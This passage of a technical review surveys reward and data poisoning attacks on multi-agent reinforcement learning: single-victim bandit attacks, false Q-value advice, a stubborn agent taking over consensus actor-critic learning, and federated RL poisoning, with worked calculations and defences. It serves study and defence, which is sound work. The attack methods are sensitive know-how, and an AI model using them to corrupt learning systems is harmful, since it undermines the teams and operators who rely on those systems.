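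Action 2 looks better, so this attacker would add more than 1 point to agent 1's records for action 1, and do the same for agent 2. Neither change is needed, since action 2 has the higher average only because agent 1 usually played it when agent 2 was playing action 1, which is good for agent 1 whichever action agent 1 plays.

The attacker's advantage depends on what the agents can see. The offline attack assumes that each agent sees everyone's recorded actions but only its own rewards. If the agents saw only their own actions, they too would compare 1.4 with 1.6, and the attacker would have to alter the data.

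Coordinated attacks can also require large changes to the rewards. Suppose the attacker wants both agents to prefer action 2 to action 1 by a margin of 1 point. When agent 2 plays action 1, agent 1 gets 2 points for action 2 and 3 for action 1, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 2 points. When agent 2 plays action 2, agent 1 gets 0 points for action 2 and 1 for action 1, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 2 points again. Agent 2's rewards need the same changes, which brings the total to 8 points if the dataset contains each pair of actions once.

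With $n$ agents and $A$ actions each, an agent's target action has to be its best choice under each of the $A^{n-1}$ combinations of actions the others might take, so each extra agent multiplies the number of combinations by $A$. For ten robots with four moves each, that is 262,144 combinations per robot in every state. The paper proves that for some datasets, the attacker must change rewards on this scale.

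The total number of changes an attacker must make grows with the number of robots, but the dataset grows just as fast, because the attack requires every joint action to appear in each state at least once. The changes per recorded reward therefore need not rise, and a larger team is less protected than the total suggests. The coverage requirement is a more serious obstacle for the attacker. Ten robots have over a million joint actions in each state, and a real log is unlikely to contain them all. If any are missing, there are some learners that the attacker cannot force to adopt the policy.

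In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues give the attacker a different goal, which is to make the target policy the only Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The attack succeeds if and only if the target policy is the only equilibrium in every game that could plausibly have produced the poisoned data.

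### One agent's rewards, the whole team's choices

A bandit problem is reinforcement learning without states. An agent chooses repeatedly among the same options and receives a random reward from the one it picks. In a cooperative bandit, several agents do this at once and pool their observations. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker who alters one agent's rewards can make the whole team choose a bad option almost all the time.

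Their main example is an algorithm called CO-UCB. In round $t$, each agent picks the option $k$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}(k) + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \log t}{2\,n(k)}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}(k)$ is the option's average reward across the team, $n(k)$ is how often the team has tried it, and $\alpha$ sets how much the agents explore. The second term is a bonus for options the team hasn't tried much.

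The attacker picks a target option. Whenever the victim tries a different option, the attacker lowers the reward the victim observes by enough to keep that option's team average at least $\Delta_0$ below the target's. The agents then return to that option only when its exploration bonus makes up the difference, which happens at most about $\alpha \log T / (2\Delta_0^2)$ times over $T$ rounds. With $\alpha = 10$, $\Delta_0 = 0.5$ and 100,000 rounds, the limit is about 230 tries per non-target option.

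With $K$ options, the total amount the attacker must falsify grows like $K \log T$, and the bound does not depend on the number of agents. This is because a team of $M$ agents that pool their rewards explores about as many times in total as one agent would alone, which is why teams share. The attacker has to falsify results only while the team is exploring, so sharing reduces the falsification needed by the same factor as it reduces exploration.

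The total doesn't show how extreme each false reward has to be. Suppose ten agents all try an option with a true reward of 0.8, and the attacker wants the team's average for it to be 0.2. The ten rewards have to add up to 2, and the nine unaltered ones add up to 7.2, so the victim's has to be −5.2. Zuo and colleagues allow this because they limit the range of average rewards but not of individual ones. If the team discarded any reward below 0 or above 1, the attacker could lower the average only to 0.72, and the agents would still prefer this option to one with a reward of 0.3. In that case a larger team would be safer. The attacker also needs to see every agent's true rewards to work out how far to lower the victim's.

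Communicating less often does not stop the attack. Zuo and colleagues adapt it to UCB-TCOM, an algorithm whose agents exchange very few messages, and again one victim is enough. They also attack a system in which only the leader explores and the followers always choose the leader's current best option. The attacker needs to target only the leader, but this is still a global attack because every follower depends on the leader.

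The attack is harder when agents have different options. Suppose one agent can choose among options 1, 2 and 3, and another only between the two better ones, 1 and 2. The attacker wants the first agent to choose 3. The second agent has to keep trying 1 and 2, and it keeps sending the first agent evidence that they are good. The attacker has to keep falsifying that evidence, so the total falsification needed grows linearly with $T$.

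A similar problem arises if the attacker only wants every agent to do badly. Suppose option 2 is the worse choice for one agent but the best available to another. If the attacker pushes the first agent onto option 2, the second agent learns from the first's honest results that option 2 is good. Zuo and colleagues therefore have the attacker look for a large group of agents that it can mislead together. Their method finds a group at least 63% as large as the largest possible one, and the amount of manipulation needed to mislead it again does not depend on its size.

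### Moving a whole group off its equilibrium

The agents in Yao and colleagues' study share nothing. Each tries to maximize its own reward and sees only that reward, after all the agents have acted. The games are strongly monotone, which roughly means that each agent's reward has a single peak as it varies its own action, and that the agents affect each other weakly enough for the group to have only one equilibrium. Suitable learning algorithms bring the agents to that equilibrium. The games need not be cooperative, and their actions come from a continuous range, which excludes a grid world with four moves.

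The attacker picks one victim, agent $k$, and replaces its true reward function $u_k$ with a false one:

$$\tilde{u}_k(x_k, x_{-k}) = u_k(x_k + \delta,\, x_{-k}) + \Delta$$

Here $x_k$ is the victim's action and $x_{-k}$ is the other agents' actions. Adding $\delta$ shifts the victim's reward curve sideways, so its best action appears to be $\delta$ lower than it is. The attacker then chooses $\Delta$ to move the curve up or down until the false curve's peak lies on the true curve. Once the victim has settled at that peak, its true and false rewards are equal, so the attacker no longer has to change anything. The total change therefore grows more slowly than $T$.

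When an attack changes one agent's behaviour, the other agents respond, and the whole group settles at a different equilibrium. Yao and colleagues simulate firms that each choose how much to produce. The price is 10 minus 0.05 times the firms' total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. With ten firms, each produces 16.4 units at equilibrium. If an attacker lowers one firm's apparent best output by 5 units, that firm ends up producing 7.3 units and the other nine produce 17.3 each.

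But an attack can move a group without harming it. In this example, the firms' combined profit rises from about 134 to 141, because they produce slightly less in total and the price goes up. If the attacker shifts the victim the other way, combined profit falls to about 127. The equilibrium of a competitive game is usually not the best outcome for the group, so a shift can help or hurt the group. Yao and colleagues note that a well-meaning planner could use the same method. In a cooperative game of this type, where all agents receive the same reward, the equilibrium is the best outcome, and any shift makes the team worse off.

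The attack has less effect in larger groups. In the firm example, a 5-unit shift changes each bystander's output by 0.9 units in a group of ten, but by only 0.1 in a group of a hundred (if the attacker shifts the victim upwards, so that no output has to go below zero). Yao and colleagues' guaranteed minimum for the shift of the whole group is also inversely proportional to the number of firms. If the attacker poisons every firm, the shift no longer shrinks as the group grows, and the attacker can move the group in any direction.

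Faster learners are again easier to attack. Yao and colleagues' attack on the fastest algorithm they consider needs a total change of order $T^{5/6}$ at most, and the algorithm provably withstands any attack whose total change grows more slowly than $T^{3/4}$. Nobody knows whether an attack between these two rates can succeed. If the designer slows the algorithm down enough, it can withstand total changes of nearly order $T$.

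Like Zuo and colleagues' attacker, this one alters a single agent's rewards, but must know the victim's reward function and see every agent's actions in each round. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) describes an attack that needs much less. The attacker is one of two players in a strongly monotone game and changes only their own actions.

The victim learns by nudging its action at random and observing whether its cost rises or falls. The attacker picks up a noisy signal of each nudge and nudges their own action in step with it. The victim then attributes the combined effect to its own nudge. Suppose the victim's cost rises by 2 when it raises its own action by one unit, and falls by 6 when the attacker raises theirs by one unit. If the attacker copies every nudge at half its size, the victim estimates its own effect as $2 - 0.5 \times 6 = -1$. It concludes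 that raising its action lowers its cost, so it raises its action when it should lower it.

If the attacker catches only half of the signals, the distortion is half as large. Smaller nudges by the victim do not remove it. Tang and colleagues prove that the players end up close to a new steady state if the copying is not too strong. The victim can defend itself by keeping its nudges secret, for example by masking them with extra randomness. Checking its rewards would not help, because they are all real.

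### Are localized attacks milder?

In advice networks, an attacker who can tamper with only one agent often does less harm than one who can tamper with them all. In Hossain and La's method, the weight $w$ that an advisee keeps on its own Q-value limits the damage. With four advisors and $w = 0.8$, each advisor has a weight of 0.05, so a false Q-value that is 10 points too high raises the advisee's entry by half a point. With $w = 0.2$, it raises the entry by 2 points. Sparse links also limit the damage, because fewer robots ask the dishonest advisor.

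Neither protection is complete, because the advisee may pass on what it has learned. Hossain and La cite work by Figura and colleagues in which one adversarial agent in a network leads all the others to adopt policies that serve its own objective. Yao and colleagues' games have no links to remove or messages to discount, because the agents affect one another only through their actions.

A global attack can be weaker than a localized one, because what an attacker can alter matters at least as much as how many agents they can reach. In Liu and Lai's one-move game, an attacker who can change every agent's actions but not their rewards fails. Zuo and colleagues' attacker misleads a whole team by changing one agent's rewards.

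It is unclear how far the strongest localized results carry over to a task like the grid world. A bandit has no states, so an action has no consequences beyond its immediate reward. Later consequences defeated the rewards-only attacker in Liu and Lai's two-move game, even though that attacker had access to both agents. A robot's moves also decide where it goes next, so an attacker limited to one robot's rewards would face the same difficulty and would have to overcome the honest robots' experience as well. Controlling a robot's behaviour has limits too. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, some target policies were out of reach whatever the attacker's agent did. False Q-values avoid the difficulty with rewards because a Q-value already includes expected future rewards, so an attacker who can send them can change the value the other robots assign to a move without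 changing where it leads.

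## How false values spread through shared knowledge

A false Q-value does no harm until another robot mixes it into its own table. In the advice networks of Hossain and La and of Hossain and colleagues, a robot does this whenever it receives advice:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = w\,Q_{\text{own}} + (1-w)\,\bar{Q}_{\text{advice}}$$

Here $\bar{Q}_{\text{advice}}$ is the mean of the Q-values the advisors sent for that state and move, and $w$ is the weight the robot gives its own value. Hossain and La set $w$ to 0.9, and Hossain and colleagues set it to 0.85. The robot applies the formula to all four moves and stores the results. It then picks one move and applies the ordinary Q-learning update to that move's entry only, so the other three entries keep the values the robot computed with the formula.

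### One false Q-value

Suppose robot A and four honest advisors all hold the correct value, 2.0, for moving right from some cell. A fifth advisor is dishonest and sends 10. The mean of the advice is 3.6. Robot A gives its own value a weight of $w = 0.9$, so it stores $0.9 \times 2.0 + 0.1 \times 3.6 = 2.16$.

Later, robot B, which also holds 2.0, asks five honest robots, including A, about the same cell. Ignoring privacy noise, A sends 2.16 and the others send 2.0. The mean is 2.032, and B stores 2.0032. The original value was 8 points too high, A's is 0.16 too high, and B's is 0.0032 too high. Each step divides the error by 50 because the advisee gives its advisors a tenth of the weight and divides that tenth equally among the five.

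A single false message therefore has little effect unless the attacker keeps sending more. A's error shrinks by a tenth each time A takes advice from robots that all hold 2.0, and also by a tenth each time A moves right and learns from the result. But if the dishonest advisor has answered everyone, the honest robots all hold 2.16, so their advice to each other contains the same error and only experience can correct it.

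In *BRNES*, the attacker knows the goal's location and the advisee's state, and tries to make a misleading move look best. It shuffles its Q-values among the four moves and adds noise comparable to the largest reward. For example, honest values of 8, 5, 4 and 2 might become 2, 8, 5 and 4 before the noise is added. Each of these is a number that an honest robot might send, but for a different move.

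### Where repeated false advice leads

Neither paper works out where a steady stream of false advice leads. The simplified calculation that follows is new here and does not come from either of them. It assumes that:

- the honest robots all hold the same value $q$ for a move
- advice arrives at every visit
- the learning target $T$, the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, is fixed and correct
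- a fraction $f$ of each robot's advisors always report the same false value $a$ (here a number, not an action).

The mean of the advice is $(1-f)q + fa$. Mixing it with the robot's own value gives

$$wq + (1-w)\left[(1-f)q + fa\right] = (1-m)q + ma, \qquad m = (1-w)f$$

so $m$ is the attacker's share of each mix. With $w = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, it is 2%. If the robot then makes the move, the learning update gives

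$$q_{\text{next}} = (1-\alpha)\left[(1-m)q + ma\right] + \alpha T$$

The value stops changing when $q_{\text{next}} = q$, which happens at

$$q = (1-\lambda)T + \lambda a, \qquad \lambda = \frac{(1-\alpha)(1-w)f}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-w)f}$$

$\lambda$ is the fraction of the distance from the truth to the false value that the settled value has moved. With Hossain and La's settings, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w = 0.9$, $\lambda$ is about 15% when a fifth of the advisors are dishonest and 26% when two fifths are. If a move is worth 8 and the attackers always report 0, the honest robots settle on about 6.8 in the first case and 5.9 in the second. With $w = 0.85$, as in *BRNES*, $\lambda$ rises to 21% and 35%. A robot that replaced its own value with the mean of the advice ($w = 0$) would end up 64% of the way to the false value with only a fifth of its advisors dishonest.

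The error, $\lambda(a - T)$, depends on the fraction and the size of the false value, but not on the size of the team. Hossain and La's attacker keeps its values within the range of possible rewards, from −1.5 to 10, to avoid detection, which also limits the error.

In this model, false advice makes the robots settle slightly faster, but on a wrong value. Each visit closes 11.8% of the remaining gap to the settled value when a fifth of the advisors are dishonest, compared with 10% when none are. Any slowdown must therefore come from how the robots act on the wrong values.

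### Moves the robots rarely make

A move that the robots never make gets no learning update, so its value changes only through advice:

$$q_{\text{next}} = (1-m)q + ma$$

This settles only at $q = a$, so the value drifts all the way to the false one, however small the attacker's share. With $w = 0.9$, it moves halfway there in about 34 visits to the state when $f = 0.2$, and in 17 when $f = 0.4$.

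Random exploration helps a little. Hossain and La's robots move at random 8% of the time, so they make any particular unpopular move on about one visit in 50. Replacing $\alpha$ in the formula with $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$ gives the average settled value of such a move. When $f = 0.2$, this average is still 91% of the way to the false value.

Suppose the robots have correctly learned that one move is worth 8 and another is worth 5. A fifth of the advisors then start reporting 10 for the worse move while telling the truth about the better one. If we ignore random moves, the robots' estimate for the worse move slowly rises and passes 8 on the 46th visit. The robots make the move, the estimate drops to about 7.7, and they go back to the better one. The estimate then rises again, and from then on they make the worse move on every seventh visit. If two fifths of the advisors are dishonest, the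 robots first make the worse move on the 23rd visit and repeat it every three or four visits. In both cases they always return to the better move, but the team loses reward each time they make the worse one.

An attacker who also reports 0 for the better move does much more damage. The worse move's value overtakes the better move's on the 22nd visit and stays higher. The honest robots then stop making the better move, so their experience no longer offsets the false reports and its value sinks towards 0, while the worse move's value settles at about 5.8. Even if the robots tried the better move at random on one visit in 50, its value would average only about 0.7.

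### What the calculation leaves out

The learning target is not really fixed, because robots compute it from the best Q-value in the next state, which may also be poisoned. Suppose the attackers' reports are too high (or too low) by the same amount $d$ in every state, and the robots are far from the goal and keep making the same moves. The settled error $e$ then has to satisfy $e = (1-\lambda)\gamma e + \lambda d$, which gives

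$$\frac{e}{d} = \frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.8, the error rises from 15% of $d$ to 47% when $f = 0.2$, and from 26% to 64% when $f = 0.4$. The direction of the error also matters, because the target uses only the highest entry for the next state. Inflating the entry for any move there can raise the target, but deflating the entry for a move that was not the best has no effect.

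Limits on advice can help either the learning robots or the attackers. Because of the 100-visit minimum in *BRNES*, a robot has usually learned a lot about its favourite moves before any false advice arrives. Once it has used up its requests, the values of the moves it makes lose about nine tenths of their error in 22 further updates if their targets are sound, while the values of moves it never makes stay wrong. But honest advisors can run out of answers first. If the dishonest ones ignore their own limit, all the advice eventually comes from them ($f = 1$), and with $w = 0.85$, $\lambda$ is then 57%.

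The calculation also keeps exploration constant. If a team explores less as it learns, it makes unpopular moves less often, so the values of those moves end up closer to the false ones. Real attackers also do not send the same number every time. Hossain and La's attacker draws fresh noise for each message, so it shifts values less consistently than a fixed $a$ would.

### An agent that ignores the others

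Even with these additions, the honest robots in the formula give some weight to the truth. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) describes an attack that reduces that weight to zero. One agent keeps sending its estimates but stops averaging in anyone else's, and every other agent ends up learning policies that optimize that agent's objective.

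This idea is older than multi-agent learning. In the DeGroot model of opinion formation, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) shows that everyone else's opinion can converge to that of a single stubborn agent, which never changes its opinion. Suppose four agents hold 0, a stubborn fifth holds 10, and each of the four takes a plain average of all five values every round. The four move to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each round, and reach 9.9 after 21 rounds.

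Learning agents get new information of their own as well as averaging. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, consider agents that average their estimates and then each take a step towards the optimum of their own private objective. They prove that one agent with a fixed value still pulls all the others to it if the steps shrink to zero. This holds as long as the stubborn agent's messages can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries, and each agent gives its neighbours at least some minimum weight.

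A neighbour might notice an agent whose value never moves, so Sundaram and Gharesifard also describe an undetectable attack, in which the attacker follows the rules exactly but pretends to have a different private objective. Suppose four honest agents prefer the values 2, 3, 3 and 4, each aiming to minimise the squared distance from its preferred value, and the attacker wants the group to settle on 10. It acts like an honest agent that prefers 38, since the average of the five is then 10. As in Xie and colleagues' network, the others cannot see its private objective, so they cannot tell that it is lying. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) concludes that agents have to give up some optimality for resilience.

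This result depends on the private objectives being arbitrary. If everyone knew that preferences always lie between 0 and 10, the attacker could claim at most 10 and would move the group only to 4.4. A stubborn agent could still move the group to 10, but at greater risk of being noticed.

An agent can have this influence without being malicious. *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks* (2014) studies networks in which some agents send information but receive none back. It finds that leaders and followers emerge, and that the leaders' performance determines the followers'. A robot that tried to protect itself from poisoning by no longer taking advice, but kept giving it, would also become a leader.

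### How one agent takes over the learning

Figura and colleagues attack an actor-critic algorithm that Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018). Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates how good each state is. The goal is to maximize the team's average reward, but each agent observes only the state, everyone's actions and its own reward. Each agent therefore also learns a reward model to estimate the team's average. After every learning step, each agent averages the parameters of its critic and reward model with those of its neighbours.

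Averaging produces the right result only if every agent has the same influence on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues therefore require each agent's weights to add up to 1, and the weights that all agents place on any one agent to add up to 1 on average. With five fully connected agents and weights of 1/5, both conditions hold. If an attacker skips the averaging step, it puts a weight of 1 on itself while the other four still give it 1/5 each, so its total is 1.8. Every other agent's total falls to 0.8. The imbalance grows with every round because the other agents keep using the attacker's estimates, while the attacker never uses theirs.

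Zhang and colleagues list robustness to malicious attacks among the advantages of doing without a central controller. This is true of attacks on the controller. But the controller's absence also means that nobody checks whether an agent has carried out the averaging step. (Hossain and colleagues describe Figura and colleagues' work as limited to centralized environments, which is a mistake, since the agents exchange parameters only with their neighbours.)

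The attacker can still learn as usual from its own rewards, so its parameters change over time as an honest agent's would. It can also make up those rewards, and because the reward model covers every agent's actions, it could in principle invent rewards for anything it wants the other agents to do.

The proof that the attack works goes roughly as follows:

1. Hold every policy fixed. The agents' policies change much more slowly than their estimates, so the estimates have time to settle for any given set of policies.
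2. Show that the estimates stay bounded. Neither the learning steps nor the averaging can send them off to infinity.
3. Find where the attacker's estimates settle. The attacker takes nothing from the others, so it is in the position of a single agent learning about its own rewards, and its estimates converge to one particular solution.
4. Show that the agents come to agree. Learning from different rewards pushes their estimates apart, but these steps shrink to zero, while the weights in the averages never fall below a fixed minimum.
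5. Put the last two together. All the agents agree, the attacker is one of them, and its estimates have settled on its own rewards, so everyone else's have too.
6. Let the policies change. Every agent now improves its policy using estimates of the attacker's rewards, and the team moves towards a policy that is locally best for the attacker.

The last step is approximate because the estimates are simplified models of the rewards and values. The final policy may therefore not be exactly optimal, even for the attacker.

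The proof also relies on restrictive assumptions. The estimates must be linear, meaning weighted sums of features, and all agents must use the same features so that each parameter means the same thing to all of them. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. There must be exactly one attacker, and it must send the same values to all its neighbours.

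If two stubborn agents hold different values, the others may never agree. Suppose four agents stand in a line. The two at the ends are stubborn and hold 0 and 10, while each of the two in the middle repeatedly averages its own value with those of its two neighbours. The middle agents settle at 3.3 and 6.7. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010), which studies people who meet at random and average their views, likewise finds that regular agents never reach consensus under general conditions when stubborn agents are present. Two attackers with the same estimates would act like one. Figura and colleagues acknowledge that more general attacks are possible but say their narrow one is enough to show that the algorithm is fragile.

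### Five agents on a grid

Figura and colleagues tested the attack on five agents in a six-by-six grid. Each agent had its own target cell and could move in four directions or stay put. At each step, it lost a point for every cell of distance from its target, counted horizontally and vertically, and another for each neighbouring agent it collided with. There were about 60.5 million possible combinations of the five agents' positions. The agents all communicated with each other and used weights of 1/5. They trained for 200 episodes, each lasting until all agents had reached their targets or 1,000 steps had passed.

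Without an attacker, all five agents learned nearly optimal policies, and in the example shown all ended on their target cells. When one agent skipped the averaging step, it quickly learned a nearly optimal policy for itself, and only it reached its target. The other four did much worse than they had without an attacker. Their estimates of the team's reward still converged, but more slowly.

This result agrees with the theorem, but the theorem covers linear estimates, and these agents used neural networks with two hidden layers. The test is also fairly easy for the attacker because its reward depends only on its own position and collisions, so the other agents can do almost anything as long as they keep out of its way. The experiment shows that the other agents stopped pursuing their own goals, but not that an attacker can teach them a particular new behaviour. Testing that would require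 a reward that depends on what they do.

### Why some minorities only slow learning

In Hossain and La's simulations, teams in which 20% or 40% of the robots were attackers still learned to reach the goal, but took longer. But in Figura and colleagues' work, a single attacker took over completely. The formula for $\lambda$ may explain this difference. The table keeps $w$ at 0.9 and varies the learning rate.

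| Learning rate $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ with 10% dishonest advisors | $\lambda$ with 20% | $\lambda$ with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 15% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Hossain and La keep the learning rate at 0.1. Each time a robot makes a move, a tenth of the new value comes from fresh experience and, with 20% attackers, only about 2% comes from false advice. These shares stay the same on every visit. In the theorem, the share from fresh experience shrinks towards zero while the attacker's share does not, so false advice eventually outweighs experience. A small attacker fraction only delays this.

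The delay can be short. Suppose the learning rate is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, and false advice makes up 2% of each mix. The value is then 36% of the way to the false value after 50 visits, 90% after 500 and 99% after 5,000.

The designer therefore has to choose between a shrinking learning rate and a fixed one. Watkins and Dayan's convergence result requires a shrinking rate, which averages out the randomness in rewards. A fixed rate leaves the values fluctuating indefinitely, but it limits how far a steady attacker can shift the value of a move that the robots keep making. It does not prevent the lock-in described earlier, in which the robots stop making the better move. Hossain and La's attacked teams were still taking more steps to reach the goal after 5,000 episodes, so false advice can do lasting harm even at a fixed rate.

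Besides using a different learning rate, Figura and colleagues' agents each give the attacker a weight of 1/5, ten times the 2% in the advice network. They also average after learning rather than before, which changes the formula slightly to $\lambda = m / [\alpha + (1-\alpha)m]$. With $m = 0.2$, the value settles 71% of the way to the attacker's even at a fixed learning rate of 0.1. This may explain why the attack did so much harm in only 200 episodes.

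An agent's own experience is also less useful in the consensus setting. Hossain and La's robots all have the same rewards, so each could eventually learn the task alone, and advice only speeds up learning. In Zhang and colleagues' network, an agent sees only its own reward, so it has to rely on the others to learn what is good for the team.

One possible remedy is to trust advice less as learning slows. If a robot always set $1-w$ equal to its learning rate, $\lambda$ would stay between 15% and 17% with a fifth of the advisors dishonest, however far the rate fell. If it reduced $1-w$ faster than the learning rate, the attacker's influence on the moves it keeps making would disappear, but so would the benefit of honest advice.

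That works only for agents that can find the right answer without each other. QD-learning, the consensus method on which Lee and Panagou build, does the opposite. Both the learning step and the weight on neighbours shrink with the number of visits, but the learning step must shrink faster. For example, if the learning step is $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit and the weight on each neighbour is $1/n^{0.4}$, they are 0.001 and 0.063 on the thousandth visit. Averaging must dominate in the long run because the agents have different private costs and would otherwise never agree on a common value. But this also lets a stubborn neighbour pull honest agents towards its own value. With the thousandth-visit numbers, an honest agent whose other neighbours agree with it would settle about 98% of the way to the stubborn neighbour's value.

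Agents that must rely on averaging therefore need to limit each neighbour's influence, for example by taking medians or trimming extreme values. After the attack paper, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) developed such a method for actor-critic agents in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They point out that a dishonest agent influences the others through its actions as well as its messages, and that its actions are hard to defend against when the agents do not know one another's policies.

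## What an attacker fraction counts

A rule that limits each neighbour's influence works only while attackers make up less than a certain share of the neighbours. Papers usually give the attackers' share as a percentage, which can be of the agents, one agent's neighbours, the messages or training data, or the weight in the final average.

Suppose an attacker controls two robots in a team of ten. All of these figures could describe the same attack:

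| What the percentage counts | Example | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Two of the ten robots | 20% |
| One robot's advisors | Two of the three robots that answer a request | 67% |
| Messages | Each attacker sends 400 messages and each honest robot sends 100 | 50% |
| Weight in the final average | Two of three advisors, when the robot keeps a weight of 0.9 on its own value | 6.7% |

The share of agents measures how many robots the attacker had to take over, while the damage to a Q-value depends on the weight. The formula for $\lambda$ combines the share of advisors with the weight and holds both fixed, but in a real team the share of advisors can change with every request.

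### Asking three robots out of nine

Suppose each honest robot in this team asks three of its nine peers, chosen at random. There are 84 ways to choose them. With two attackers, 35 of the 84 include no attacker, so the robot asks at least one attacker 58% of the time. Seven include both attackers, so attackers outnumber honest advisors 8% of the time. With four attackers, the robot asks at least one 88% of the time, and attackers outnumber honest advisors 40% of the time, almost five times as often as with two.

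This matters if the robot uses the median, the middle one of the three answers. One attacker can't push the median outside the range of the two honest answers, but two attackers who report the same number decide it. The median fails this way on one request in 12, even though attackers make up only 22% of the advisors in a sample on average. If all eight honest robots ask at once, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them gets two attackers. That robot may then pass the false value on.

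Asking more peers helps most when there are few attackers. With two attackers, a robot that asks five peers always gets an honest majority. With four attackers, asking five peers only reduces the chance of an attacker majority from 40% to 36%, and the robot has to ask all nine to guarantee an honest majority.

In larger teams, the sample size matters more than the team size. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), which studies servers that consult only some of the agents in each round, uses a standard bound. If a fraction $\beta$ of the agents are attackers and the server picks $m$ agents at random, the chance that attackers make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the sample (with $\alpha > \beta$) is at most

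$$e^{-m D(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

With 20% attackers, a sample of 21 is enough to keep the chance of attackers making up at least half of it below 1%. With 40% attackers, the bound requires a sample of 226. The bound is an upper limit on that chance, so smaller samples may be enough. At a 1% chance per round, attackers would still make up at least half the sample in about ten rounds out of a thousand.

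### Attackers who choose their position

These figures assume that robots choose their advisors at random, which an attacker may be able to prevent. In Hossain and La's grid world, robots ask only nearby robots for advice, so two attackers that follow one robot could be most of its advisors at every request, even though they are only 20% of the team. If the robots were linked in a ring and each received information only from the two next to it, attackers on both sides of a robot would supply everything it received.

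The same problem can arise when a designer divides the agents into groups. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fang, Wang and Gong split 30 agents into five groups of six, train one policy per group, and let the five policies vote on each action. In a pole-balancing task with 40% attackers, the team did about as well as one that was not attacked.

But 40% of 30 agents is 12, enough to put four attackers in each of three groups. If each group takes the median of its members' updates, those 12 attackers control three of the five policies, and therefore the vote. Random assignment would produce this arrangement about once in 2,600 tries. The paper suggests assigning agents by running their identity numbers through a fixed scrambling formula (hashing). An attacker who knew the formula and could choose identity numbers could pick ones that produce this arrangement.

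### One poisoned agent in a small team

In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, the journal version of their study of local environment poisoning, Ma, Etesami and Rathi tested how large a team one attacker can harm. Each agent trains in its own copy of the environment, and the server takes a plain average of their policies.

The attacker changes only the rewards that one agent observes in its own copy. It doesn't know how the environment works and can't see the other agents' data. It replaces the agent's list of recorded rewards $R$ with

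$$\hat{R} = R - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_R J}{\lVert \nabla_R J \rVert}$$

Here $J$ is the quantity the agent's learning algorithm tries to maximize, $\nabla_R J$ is how much $J$ rises per unit increase in each reward, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Suppose the list contains two rewards of 1, and $J$ rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 4 per unit of the second. With a budget of 1, the attacker lowers the rewards to 0.4 and 0.2. The agent then trains on these false rewards and sends the resulting policy to the server.

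In some of the learning algorithms, the agents also share a critic. The attacker trains a private critic on the true rewards to work out which changes would do the most harm, and sends the server a public critic trained on the false rewards. In the 2023 version of the study, Ma and colleagues found that using two critics did more damage than using one for both purposes.

The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, holding up an inverted pendulum, landing a simulated spacecraft, and making simulated bodies hop, walk or run. Training lasted 200 rounds, and the results are averages over five runs. In most experiments the budget was 1, the reward for one good move in the pole-balancing task. Because the budget covers the whole list of rewards, an attacker who spread it evenly over 300 steps would change each reward by about 0.06.

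With the simpler of two learning algorithms, one attacker could harm teams of up to four agents in the pole-balancing and hopping tasks, and up to three in the pendulum and walking tasks. The limits were similar with the other algorithm. In pole-balancing, the attack failed against a team of five, so at this budget one attacker in four was enough but one in five was not. The 2023 version describes the harm as very clear in pole-balancing but less clear in the pendulum task.

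Honest agents can dilute an attack until it fails. Suppose each honest agent's training moves a parameter by +1 per round and one attacker's moves it by −3. In a team of four, the average is $(3-3)/4 = 0$, and the team makes no progress. In a team of five, it is $(4-3)/5 = 0.2$, so the team still learns, but slowly. If an attacker's update is $s$ times as large as an honest agent's and in the opposite direction, the team stops learning when the attacker fraction reaches $1/(1+s)$. This threshold is 50% for $s = 1$, 25% for $s = 3$ and 1% for $s = 99$.

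In the experiments, a stronger attacker succeeded at a much lower fraction. When Ma and colleagues raised the budget from 1 to 100, one attacker could harm a team of 100. An attacker fraction therefore means little unless readers also know how much each attacker may change.

Ma and colleagues compared their attack with one that subtracts a random number between 0 and 1 from each reward. With the more sophisticated learning algorithm, PPO, the random attack hardly reduced the team's performance, which they attribute to the strength of the honest agents. Over 300 steps, the random attack changes the rewards by about 10 in total on the paper's own measure, against 1 for the targeted attack, but its changes are poorly targeted. In the pole-balancing task, an agent that should earn 1 for each step still earns about 0.5 on average, so it still earns more by keeping the pole up for longer.

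Their theorem also shows the dilution. For one attacker in a team of $n$ who poisons a single round, the proof gives

$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \le J_{\text{clean}} - \frac{\epsilon\lambda B}{n} + \frac{L\epsilon^2}{2}$$

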